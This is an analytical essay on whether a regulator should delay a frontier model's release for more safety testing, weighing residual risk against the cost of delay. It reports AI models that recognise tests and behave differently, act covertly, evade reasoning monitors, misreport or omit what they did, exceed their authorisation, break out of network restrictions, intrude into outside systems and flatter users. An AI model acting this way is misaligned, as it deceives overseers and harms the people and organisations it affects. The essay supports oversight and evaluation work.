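Small changes in wording matter too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for being right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

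These were not safety tests. Kelly and colleagues based their questions on ones that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Still, a model that answers a question correctly once may fail on a slightly different version, and there is no obvious reason to expect refusals to be more consistent than other answers.

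### From clean tests to the remaining risk

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a model fails on requests like those in the test. The regulator also wants to know how likely it is that Alder's model has a serious fault of any kind, such as a hole in its safeguards or a tendency to attack other companies' systems. The regulator can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, if it has figures for the chance of a serious fault before any testing (the prior) and the detection rate.

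Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models like Alder's, or 5%, have a serious fault. Tests that detect 70% of faulty models catch 35 of them and miss 15. Ignoring false alarms, the other 950 models all pass. That makes 965 models that pass, so the chance that one of them has a serious fault is 15/965, or about 1.6%.

In general:

remaining risk = prior × (1 − detection rate) ÷ [prior × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − prior)]

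| Chance of a serious fault before testing | Remaining risk at a detection rate of 30% | At 70% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

False alarms hardly change the remaining risk. If the tests wrongly flagged one sound model in ten, the risk in Alder's case would be 1.7% instead of 1.6%. The detection rate matters much more. With a detection rate of 30%, a clean evaluation lowers the risk only from 5% to 3.6%, and a regulator who was worried before the tests should still be worried. At 95%, it lowers the risk to about 0.3%.

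Nobody knows the prior probability of a serious fault or the rate at which tests detect one. There have been too few releases to settle the prior from experience. By the rule of three, even 60 earlier models without a serious fault would be compatible with a fault rate of 5%, and none of the 60 would have been as capable as Alder's. The detection rate is even harder to estimate, because testers learn which faults they missed only when those faults appear in use. An official who enters 70% for the detection rate is making a judgement about the quality of Alder's tests.

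Tests can also be much better at detecting some kinds of fault than others, which a single detection rate does not show. Suppose that 40 of the 50 faulty models have a familiar kind of fault, which the tests catch 85% of the time, and 10 have an unfamiliar kind, which the tests catch 10% of the time. The tests then catch 34 models with the familiar kind and 1 with the unfamiliar kind, so the overall detection rate is still 70%. But 9 of the 15 faulty models that pass have the unfamiliar kind, so its share of the faults rises from a fifth before testing to three fifths afterwards. If Alder's model still has a fault, it is probably one that Alder's tests are bad at finding, and repeating those tests would probably miss it again.

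### Models that recognise a test

A model could behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Testers would be very unlikely to find this fault, however many trials they ran.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people spotted tests more easily when the transcript showed a model using tools to carry out a task, which is the setting that matters most for unauthorised actions. Models have become much more capable since then, and Bengio and colleagues reported in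 2026 that it had become more common for them to tell tests from real use.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, as Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Working at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, they trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers showed that a model was less likely to act covertly when it believed this. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

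Testers can check whether a model's results are misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on the tests, and concluded that this was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could detect bad conduct. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reviewing a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. If Alder has done nothing similar, its clean results on tests of conduct deserve less weight.

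### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model may also fail a capability test because the testers did not get it to perform at its best. Evaluators call this work "elicitation", and it includes giving the model suitable tools and instructions, and enough computing time and attempts.

An evaluation with few attempts can miss something a model is able to do. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a tester who stops after three tries has a 34% chance of seeing only failures. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 tries. The later version also succeeded in 3 of 10 tries on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. A developer that tests an early version and sells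 a later one may therefore be selling a model with abilities it never measured.

A recent case is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to be its hardest hacking test. AISI spent five months on it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security architecture. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberate way in. The model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research division. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

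Two models solved Zero Energy, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

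With running times that long, a shorter test could easily have come back clean. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes would have counted as failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside assessment, was more reassuring. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

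The two tests differed, though, and AISI's was easier than intended in some respects. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated protection was running, but there were no human defenders, some Windows security features were off, and the software lacked the newest patches. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

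AISI considers its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. The same limitation applies to any capability test that Alder ran, and it matters most for a clean result. Although a success shows that a model can do the task, a failure shows only that it did not manage the task under those conditions.

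### Tests that capable models outgrow

Evaluators also struggle to write tests that are hard enough. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. To find a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. In March 2026, none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

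The result also depended heavily on whether a few tasks were included. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate.

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy, so a test can be out of date by the time it is ready.

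Work that needs judgement is harder to measure because no program can mark it. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, people still have to design the tests, and their time is scarce. Just having two skilled people try each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. A developer that gives outside testers a few days, as OpenAI reportedly did with o3, will mostly get results from existing tests.

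By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work, because test designers prefer tidy tasks with clear answers. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier and models handle much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, alarming capability results deserve some discount and clean ones deserve more trust, since a model that fails at a tidy version of a task is unlikely to manage the messy one. But his argument is about average performance at work, which matters less when an attacker can try a thousand networks and needs only a few successes.

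### A release that passed its tests

Safety evaluations miss some faults because nobody thought to test for them. The clearest public example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans, and many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

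*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI released a sycophantic model despite testing it first. OpenAI had run automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by experts, and had let a small share of users try the new version. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said it felt slightly off. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the experts' unease. It later traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

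The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI would have got the same clean result however many times it ran its existing tests, because those tests did not measure the problem. The only warning came from people whose impressions could not be expressed as a score. A regulator reviewing Alder's evaluation should therefore ask to see such comments as well as the scores.

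The story also supports the case against holds. Within days, users exposed a fault that testing had missed, and OpenAI could reverse the update because it controlled the model. Alder could do the same, though this would not undo any earlier harm.

Testers sometimes find such a fault by luck. In 2026, AISI discovered unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during a routine exercise that compared two simulated networks to measure hacking ability. It tested seven models over 122 runs. Without that exercise, AISI might have learned of the behaviour much later.

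### Whether incomplete tests justify a hold

Opponents of a hold can accept all of this and still object that a clean evaluation is evidence of safety. In Alder's case, it cuts the chance of a serious fault by about two thirds, from 5% to 1.6%. A regulator who would have treated a bad result as a reason to stop the release must also treat a good one as a reason to allow it. Opponents can add that testing will still be incomplete after six months or six years, so if incompleteness were enough to justify a hold, no model could ever be released.

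A safety evaluation with no failures in 3,000 requests can still miss rare ones, just as a drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000. Regulators approve drugs on such evidence and monitor for rare harms afterwards. Withholding every drug until nobody could think of another test would do more harm.

Those who favour a hold have two good answers. First, a rare side effect harms patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug as reports come in. But once somebody publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can use it the same day. Second, a large jump in capability raises the regulator's prior, because a more capable model can do more damage, so a flaw that used to be minor may now be serious. It probably also lowers the detection rate, because the testers designed their tests around weaker models. If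 the prior were 20% and the detection rate 30%, the remaining risk would be about 15%, and few people would want to release a model with that much risk.

The objection is still right that incomplete testing alone cannot justify a delay. Testing is incomplete for every model, so the regulator cannot use that fact to decide which ones to delay. To justify delaying Alder's model, the regulator needs to identify a specific gap that more testing might close, such as capability runs that stopped after a few hours, safeguard tests run only by Alder's own staff, or no check on whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

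## What more months of testing could find

The value of a hold on Alder depends on what its testers do with the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies had to use them to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes something close to the hold on Alder, in which laboratories would keep developing models at full speed but put each new one through a hardening phase before wide release, much as a new drug goes through trials. A drug trial has a protocol that fixes in advance what the doctors will measure and in how many patients, and a proposal for six months of further testing means little until it also specifies the tests.

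### The work and the time it takes

The quickest step is to review the records of past tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and discovered that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. Alder could search its own logs in the same way before running any new tests.

Expert red-teaming takes longer because it depends on people. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, access to successive versions for several months (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). Developers have since automated much of this work. After reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance" (The Decoder's *OpenAI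 updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Automated attackers can try thousands of variations on a known trick overnight. Alder has presumably done that already, so extra months would mainly give specialists time to think of new tricks.

To learn whether a model helps novices do harm, researchers give one group of untrained people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well each does on a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. The study can take a few weeks if the volunteers only write a plan, but it takes months if they have to carry out the techniques in a laboratory, because cells grow slowly and beginners need time to fail and try again. Researchers need about 200 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% at the usual significance level.

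Developers under commercial pressure look for faster options than a long study. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. The company delayed the launch, tested for almost a week, concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and released it (Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025)). Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that three months later, evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build such weapons, and Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards. If the safeguards work, a developer that assumes its model is dangerous and adds them does not have to wait for a long study.

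Long agent tests take much longer to build than to run. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on it took under two days, and testers can do many runs at once.

Outside evaluators need time to learn how a company works. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations deep access. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and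 Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

Companies and evaluators often disagree over access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi complains that companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If Alder and its evaluators wait until the hold begins to negotiate access, they could easily lose the first month.

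More months of testing could also find flaws in other companies' software. When OpenAI tested Astra on recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the engine's maintainers. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and users must then install the repair. Unlike everything else on the list, finding and repairing these flaws would reduce harm even if Alder's model had no faults, because attackers with a capable model would have fewer flaws to exploit.

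The times below are illustrative estimates for Alder.

| Work | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading logs of earlier tests | 1 to 2 weeks | Finding faults |
| Expert red-teaming | 1 to 3 months | Finding faults |
| Novice study on paper | 3 to 6 weeks | Finding faults |
| Novice study in a laboratory | 4 to 6 months | Finding faults |
| Long agent runs on existing simulations | 1 to 2 weeks | Finding faults |
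| Building and running a new simulation | 5 to 6 months | Finding faults |
| Outside evaluation with deep access | 2 to 3 months | Finding faults |
| Retraining the model or building new filters | 1 to 2 months a round | Fixing faults |
| Patching software the model could attack | 3 months or more | Fixing other people's faults |

Different teams can do most of this work at the same time, so the slowest necessary item determines how long the delay lasts. All the fault-finding work on the list except a laboratory study and a new simulation fits into about three months. A regulator that wants six months should be able to say which of those two it needs, or explain why it expects to need time for repairs.

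### Finding and fixing in the delays of 2026

Developers voluntarily delayed several models in 2026 and spent much of the time on repairs. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*) while it added further precautions.

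OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview. Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and preventing it from giving up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI calls "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it had become worse at staying within its authorisation.

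OpenAI's tests found all these problems less than a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra, but fixing them took longer. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model further reinforcement learning, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). The delay seems to have covered only the flagship, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new, cheaper Sol model with a GPT-6.1 Sol that already had a public price.

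OpenAI repaired some of the faults in those seven weeks. Its safety report on the new models, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had sunk GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was less resistant to jailbreaks too, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals. Repairs like these partly change the model, so testers have to examine it again.

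GPT-6 Astra came out several weeks late because OpenAI was strengthening its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. In one test, based on the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. These are different models, so the delay may explain only a small part of the improvement.

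Anthropic also knew of a weakness when it paused general releases. Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November, which Johnson quotes, that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic separately postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve alignment. It had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Of the two steps, only the release pause resembles holding a model for testing, because nobody can test a model that does not exist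 yet.

Tech Trenches doubts that either step means much, since outsiders cannot see Anthropic's schedule and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The blog concedes that the schedule probably did change, because the company told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions that Amodei wrote of a longer delay, in which Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June.

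None of these delays is a good precedent for holding a model whose tests found no problems. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly had a known weakness to repair, and their experience suggests a repair takes weeks to a few months. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay is closer to Alder's case, since Anthropic had only a suspicion. Anthropic found nothing alarming, and the delay lasted about a week.

### A discovery curve for Alder

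With so little evidence, the regulator needs an explicit assumption about how quickly further testing would find a fault. A simple one is that each month of testing has the same chance of finding any serious fault that is still there. The share of remaining faults found after *t* months is then

*d*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−0.153*t*)

The discovery rate of 0.153 is illustrative. At that rate, each month of testing finds about 14% of the faults remaining at the start of the month and misses 86%. After three months, testers have missed about 63% of the original faults (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86) and found 37%.

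Of every 965 models that passed Alder's own tests, 15 had a serious fault, so the remaining risk was 1.6%. Applying the curve to those 15 gives the following results.

| Further testing | Share of remaining faults found | Chance that the testing finds a serious fault in Alder's model | Remaining risk if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 1 month | 14% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
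| 3 months | 37% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 6 months | 60% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 12 months | 84% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Each month of testing finds fewer faults than the last because fewer are left to find. The first month finds 14% of the original faults and the sixth finds about 7%. Extending the delay from six months to twelve raises the total found from 60% to 84%, so the second six months find 24% of the original faults, compared with 60% in the first six.

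The chance of finding anything is also small throughout. On these figures, the regulator would have to hold about 107 models like Alder's for six months each to find a serious fault in one. That could still be worthwhile if the fault were severe enough, but officials should expect to find no serious fault in almost every such hold.

Faults must be fixed as well as found before the model is safe to release. If repairs take seven weeks, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, a fault found in the last seven weeks of the hold will still be there when the hold ends. Only about 49% of the remaining faults would then be found and fixed within six months, even if every repair worked the first time.

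### When the curve fails

Some faults are harder to find than others, so a curve with a single detection rate is too simple. Of the 15 faulty models that passed Alder's tests, six had a familiar kind of fault and nine an unfamiliar kind. Suppose six months of testing finds 90% of the familiar faults and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. That makes nine of the 15, or 60%, as the curve predicts. But nearly all the remaining faults are unfamiliar, and another six months would find only 45% of the remainder, where the curve predicts 60%. Real testing probably finds faults faster than the curve predicts at first and more slowly later, which favours a short hold over a long one.

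No test exists for some faults, as was the case with GPT-4o's flattery. If testers have no way to detect a third of the remaining faults, six months of testing would find 40% of them instead of 60%, and even unlimited testing could not find more than 67%.

A model that recognises tests causes the same problem on a larger scale. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe. More months of the same tests would not have helped them. OpenAI released the model anyway, and a few days later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

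Testing can also produce findings unevenly. A team building a new simulation may learn nothing for five months and then a great deal in a week, once the simulation is ready. A three-month hold would end before then, so the regulator would have delayed the release without getting any results from the simulation. In this case a longer hold can be more worthwhile than a short one, but only if the regulator knows which test it is waiting for.

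### Whether release finds faults faster

Many developers think the best way to find faults is to let people use the model. OpenAI (2025) lists "iterative deployment" (releasing models in steps and learning from each) among the foundations of its safety framework.

Release can reveal rare faults that private testing would probably miss. If a fault appears once in a million ordinary requests, Alder's 3,000 test requests had about a 0.3% chance of triggering it. With 10 million requests a day, customers would trigger it about ten times on the first day. No private testing programme comes near that volume, and customers also do things that testers would never think of. Outsiders also have a good record of noticing problems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents, including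 an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties reported them (The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

But a fault can appear ten times a day without anyone reporting it. In some of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, models hid their mistakes from users, and users who are fooled don't know there is anything to report. A criminal who finds a way past Alder's filters has good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders noticed the intrusions at Hugging Face and RubyGems because they were the victims, and they noticed only after the damage was done.

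How much this matters depends on whether anyone can reverse the harm once they know about it. Similarly, one of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to prepare for in advance is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

| Fault | Who would notice after release | What anyone could still put right |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or poor advice | Users, within days | Alder can restore an older version; some users will already have acted on the advice |
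| False reports of finished work | Users who check the work | Users can usually redo it |
| Unauthorised entry into another company's systems | The victim, sooner or later | The victim can shut the model out, but cannot recover secrets that have leaked |
| Help for criminals in exploiting unknown software flaws | Victims, after an attack | Software makers can repair the flaw; the losses remain |
| Help in making a pathogen | Possibly nobody before an outbreak | Almost nothing, since nobody can recall the instructions |

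The developers are right about flattery and sloppy reporting. Customers would find such faults faster than testers could, and Alder could correct most of them within days, so delaying the model to look for them would be a mistake. But release is a dangerous way to learn about pathogen risks, because the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. Private testing is slow and incomplete, but only private testing can find these risks in time.

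Cyberattacks are the hard case because a hospital cannot undo a week without its computers, but software makers can repair the flaw that let the attackers in, and each attack that defenders detect helps them stop the next. Whether Alder should release the model and learn about such attacks from customers depends on how many victims there would be before defenders caught up. The case for testing first is strong if one jailbreak would let thousands of people attack at once, and much weaker if Alder's monitoring would catch most attackers on their first attempts. The regulator can ask Alder to demonstrate that monitoring in a few weeks of red-teaming.

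## What six months of waiting costs

People keep their existing models during a hold, so the public loses only the extra benefit that Alder's model would have brought over the best models on the market. If a programmer would take a day to fix a fault by hand, two hours with a current model and one hour with Alder's, they lose one hour to the hold.

Some much larger figures measure the value of all generative AI, not the cost of delaying one model. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates that in July 2026 generative AI was worth $183 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. Half of that is more than $90 billion, which is what they would lose if every chatbot in the country were switched off for six months.

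### Losses to the public and losses to Alder

A hold also costs Alder money. Its rivals gain some of what it loses, so the regulator should count Alder's loss separately from the public's.

| Loss | Who bears it | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better or faster work and services | Customers and the people they serve | Nobody |
| Research results, including medical ones | Patients and other researchers | Nobody |
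| Discovery and repair of software flaws | Users of the software | Attackers |
| Sales of the new model | Alder | Rivals that sell to the same customers |
| Return on money already spent | Alder's investors | Rivals' investors, in part |
| Lead over other developers | Alder | Rivals |

Alder's lost sales are larger than the loss to society, because a customer who cannot buy the model keeps the money or spends it on something else. Society loses only the profit that no other company earns instead. But Alder still has to pay its bills. For illustration, if it borrowed $3 billion at 10% a year to build the model, six months of interest would cost it $150 million.

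Profits can also greatly understate the public's loss. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the late twentieth century. If that held for Alder, every dollar of its profit would come with more than $30 of benefit to other people. But Nordhaus studied whole technologies, and Alder's model would compete with fairly close substitutes. A company in that position earns much of its money by taking customers from others, so its profits could even exceed the benefit it adds.

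Losses in research may take years to appear. If the delay means scientists find a promising drug six months later, it will probably reach patients about six months later too, perhaps in the late 2030s. There is no such loss if current models could have helped the scientists find the drug just as soon. The loss to cyber defence is easier to avoid, because Alder's staff can use the model to look for flaws in other companies' software during the hold.

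### How fast a model ages

METR puts the doubling time for the length of task AI can complete at 3.6 months. On that trend, the best models at the end of a six-month hold will handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the best models at its start (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). That would take public models from 27-hour tasks in November 2026 to about 86-hour tasks by the following May.

The loss from a given delay depends heavily on how fast AI models are improving. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that METR's time horizon measure was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

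| Length of delay | Growth in task length at the current pace | At the pace before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |

The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure showed no slowdown. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in a study of Anthropic, estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate was also very uncertain. It saw nothing likely to slow progress much in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that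 conclusion.

These measurements favour the kinds of work that AI developers have tried hardest to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. In the OpenAI data that Naam cites, the length of tasks that models complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

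Even if the factor of 3.2 is right, a newer model is not necessarily 3.2 times as useful. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Moving from one-hour tasks to three-hour tasks might transform a business, while moving from 30 hours to 90 might change little because someone has to check the work every day anyway. The second move could also turn out to matter more than the first.

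A delay shortens the model's useful life, because newer models will replace it on the same date whether or not the regulator delays it. Alder cannot recover the lost time by selling it for longer afterwards. If Alder's model handles tasks three times as long as any model on the market can, the trend in task length implies that other models would catch up in a little under six months. Alder might not release the model at all and sell its successor instead, much as OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2.

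The public loses less from each month of delay as other models improve. If Alder's advantage fell steadily to zero over the six months, the total loss would be half as large as if the advantage had lasted. A regulator who multiplies the first month's loss by six will therefore overestimate the total if rivals keep releasing better models.

### What users would accept to give AI up

There is no data on the benefit of an unreleased model, but economists have tried to measure what people gain from existing ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for an amount chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to draw a demand curve, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month. They multiplied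 this by 115 million users and 12 months to get $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's $183 billion is an update by the same team.

Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier written in The Wall Street Journal that Americans gained $97 billion from AI tools in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for the main developers. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the passage.

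Most people would ask for much less than the average. In March 2026, half of all users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11. Another 12% refused even $500, and these people account for much of the total value. They are also the most likely to want a more capable model. Regular use was the survey's strongest predictor of a high valuation, and people who used AI at work or for technical help also valued it more.

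In the survey, people who used several AI tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also gave similar answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user may find it easy to replace one tool with another. If so, most people would hardly notice if one new model were missing. More than four in five use AI to look things up, which current models already do well.

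The other clue is how valuations changed as models improved. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average monthly value per user rose by $26.50, or about $3 billion across 115 million users. That increase reflects eight months of progress by every developer and whatever people learned about using the tools. From March to July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, although Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models around that time. The samples were small, so chance could explain some of this. Still, a single model's extra value to American consumers is probably between almost nothing and $3 billion a month.

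The method biases the total in both directions. The question was hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may use AI more than others. People also usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Nobody outside Alder has its model yet, so the proper measure for the hold is what people would pay for access, which is likely to be lower. But the researchers also lowered the total by counting no one's valuation above $500 and leaving out companies' gains and any effect on scientific discovery. Those omissions matter a good deal for Alder, since businesses and laboratories would probably gain more than the average person from a model that can work alone for days.

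### Effects on work

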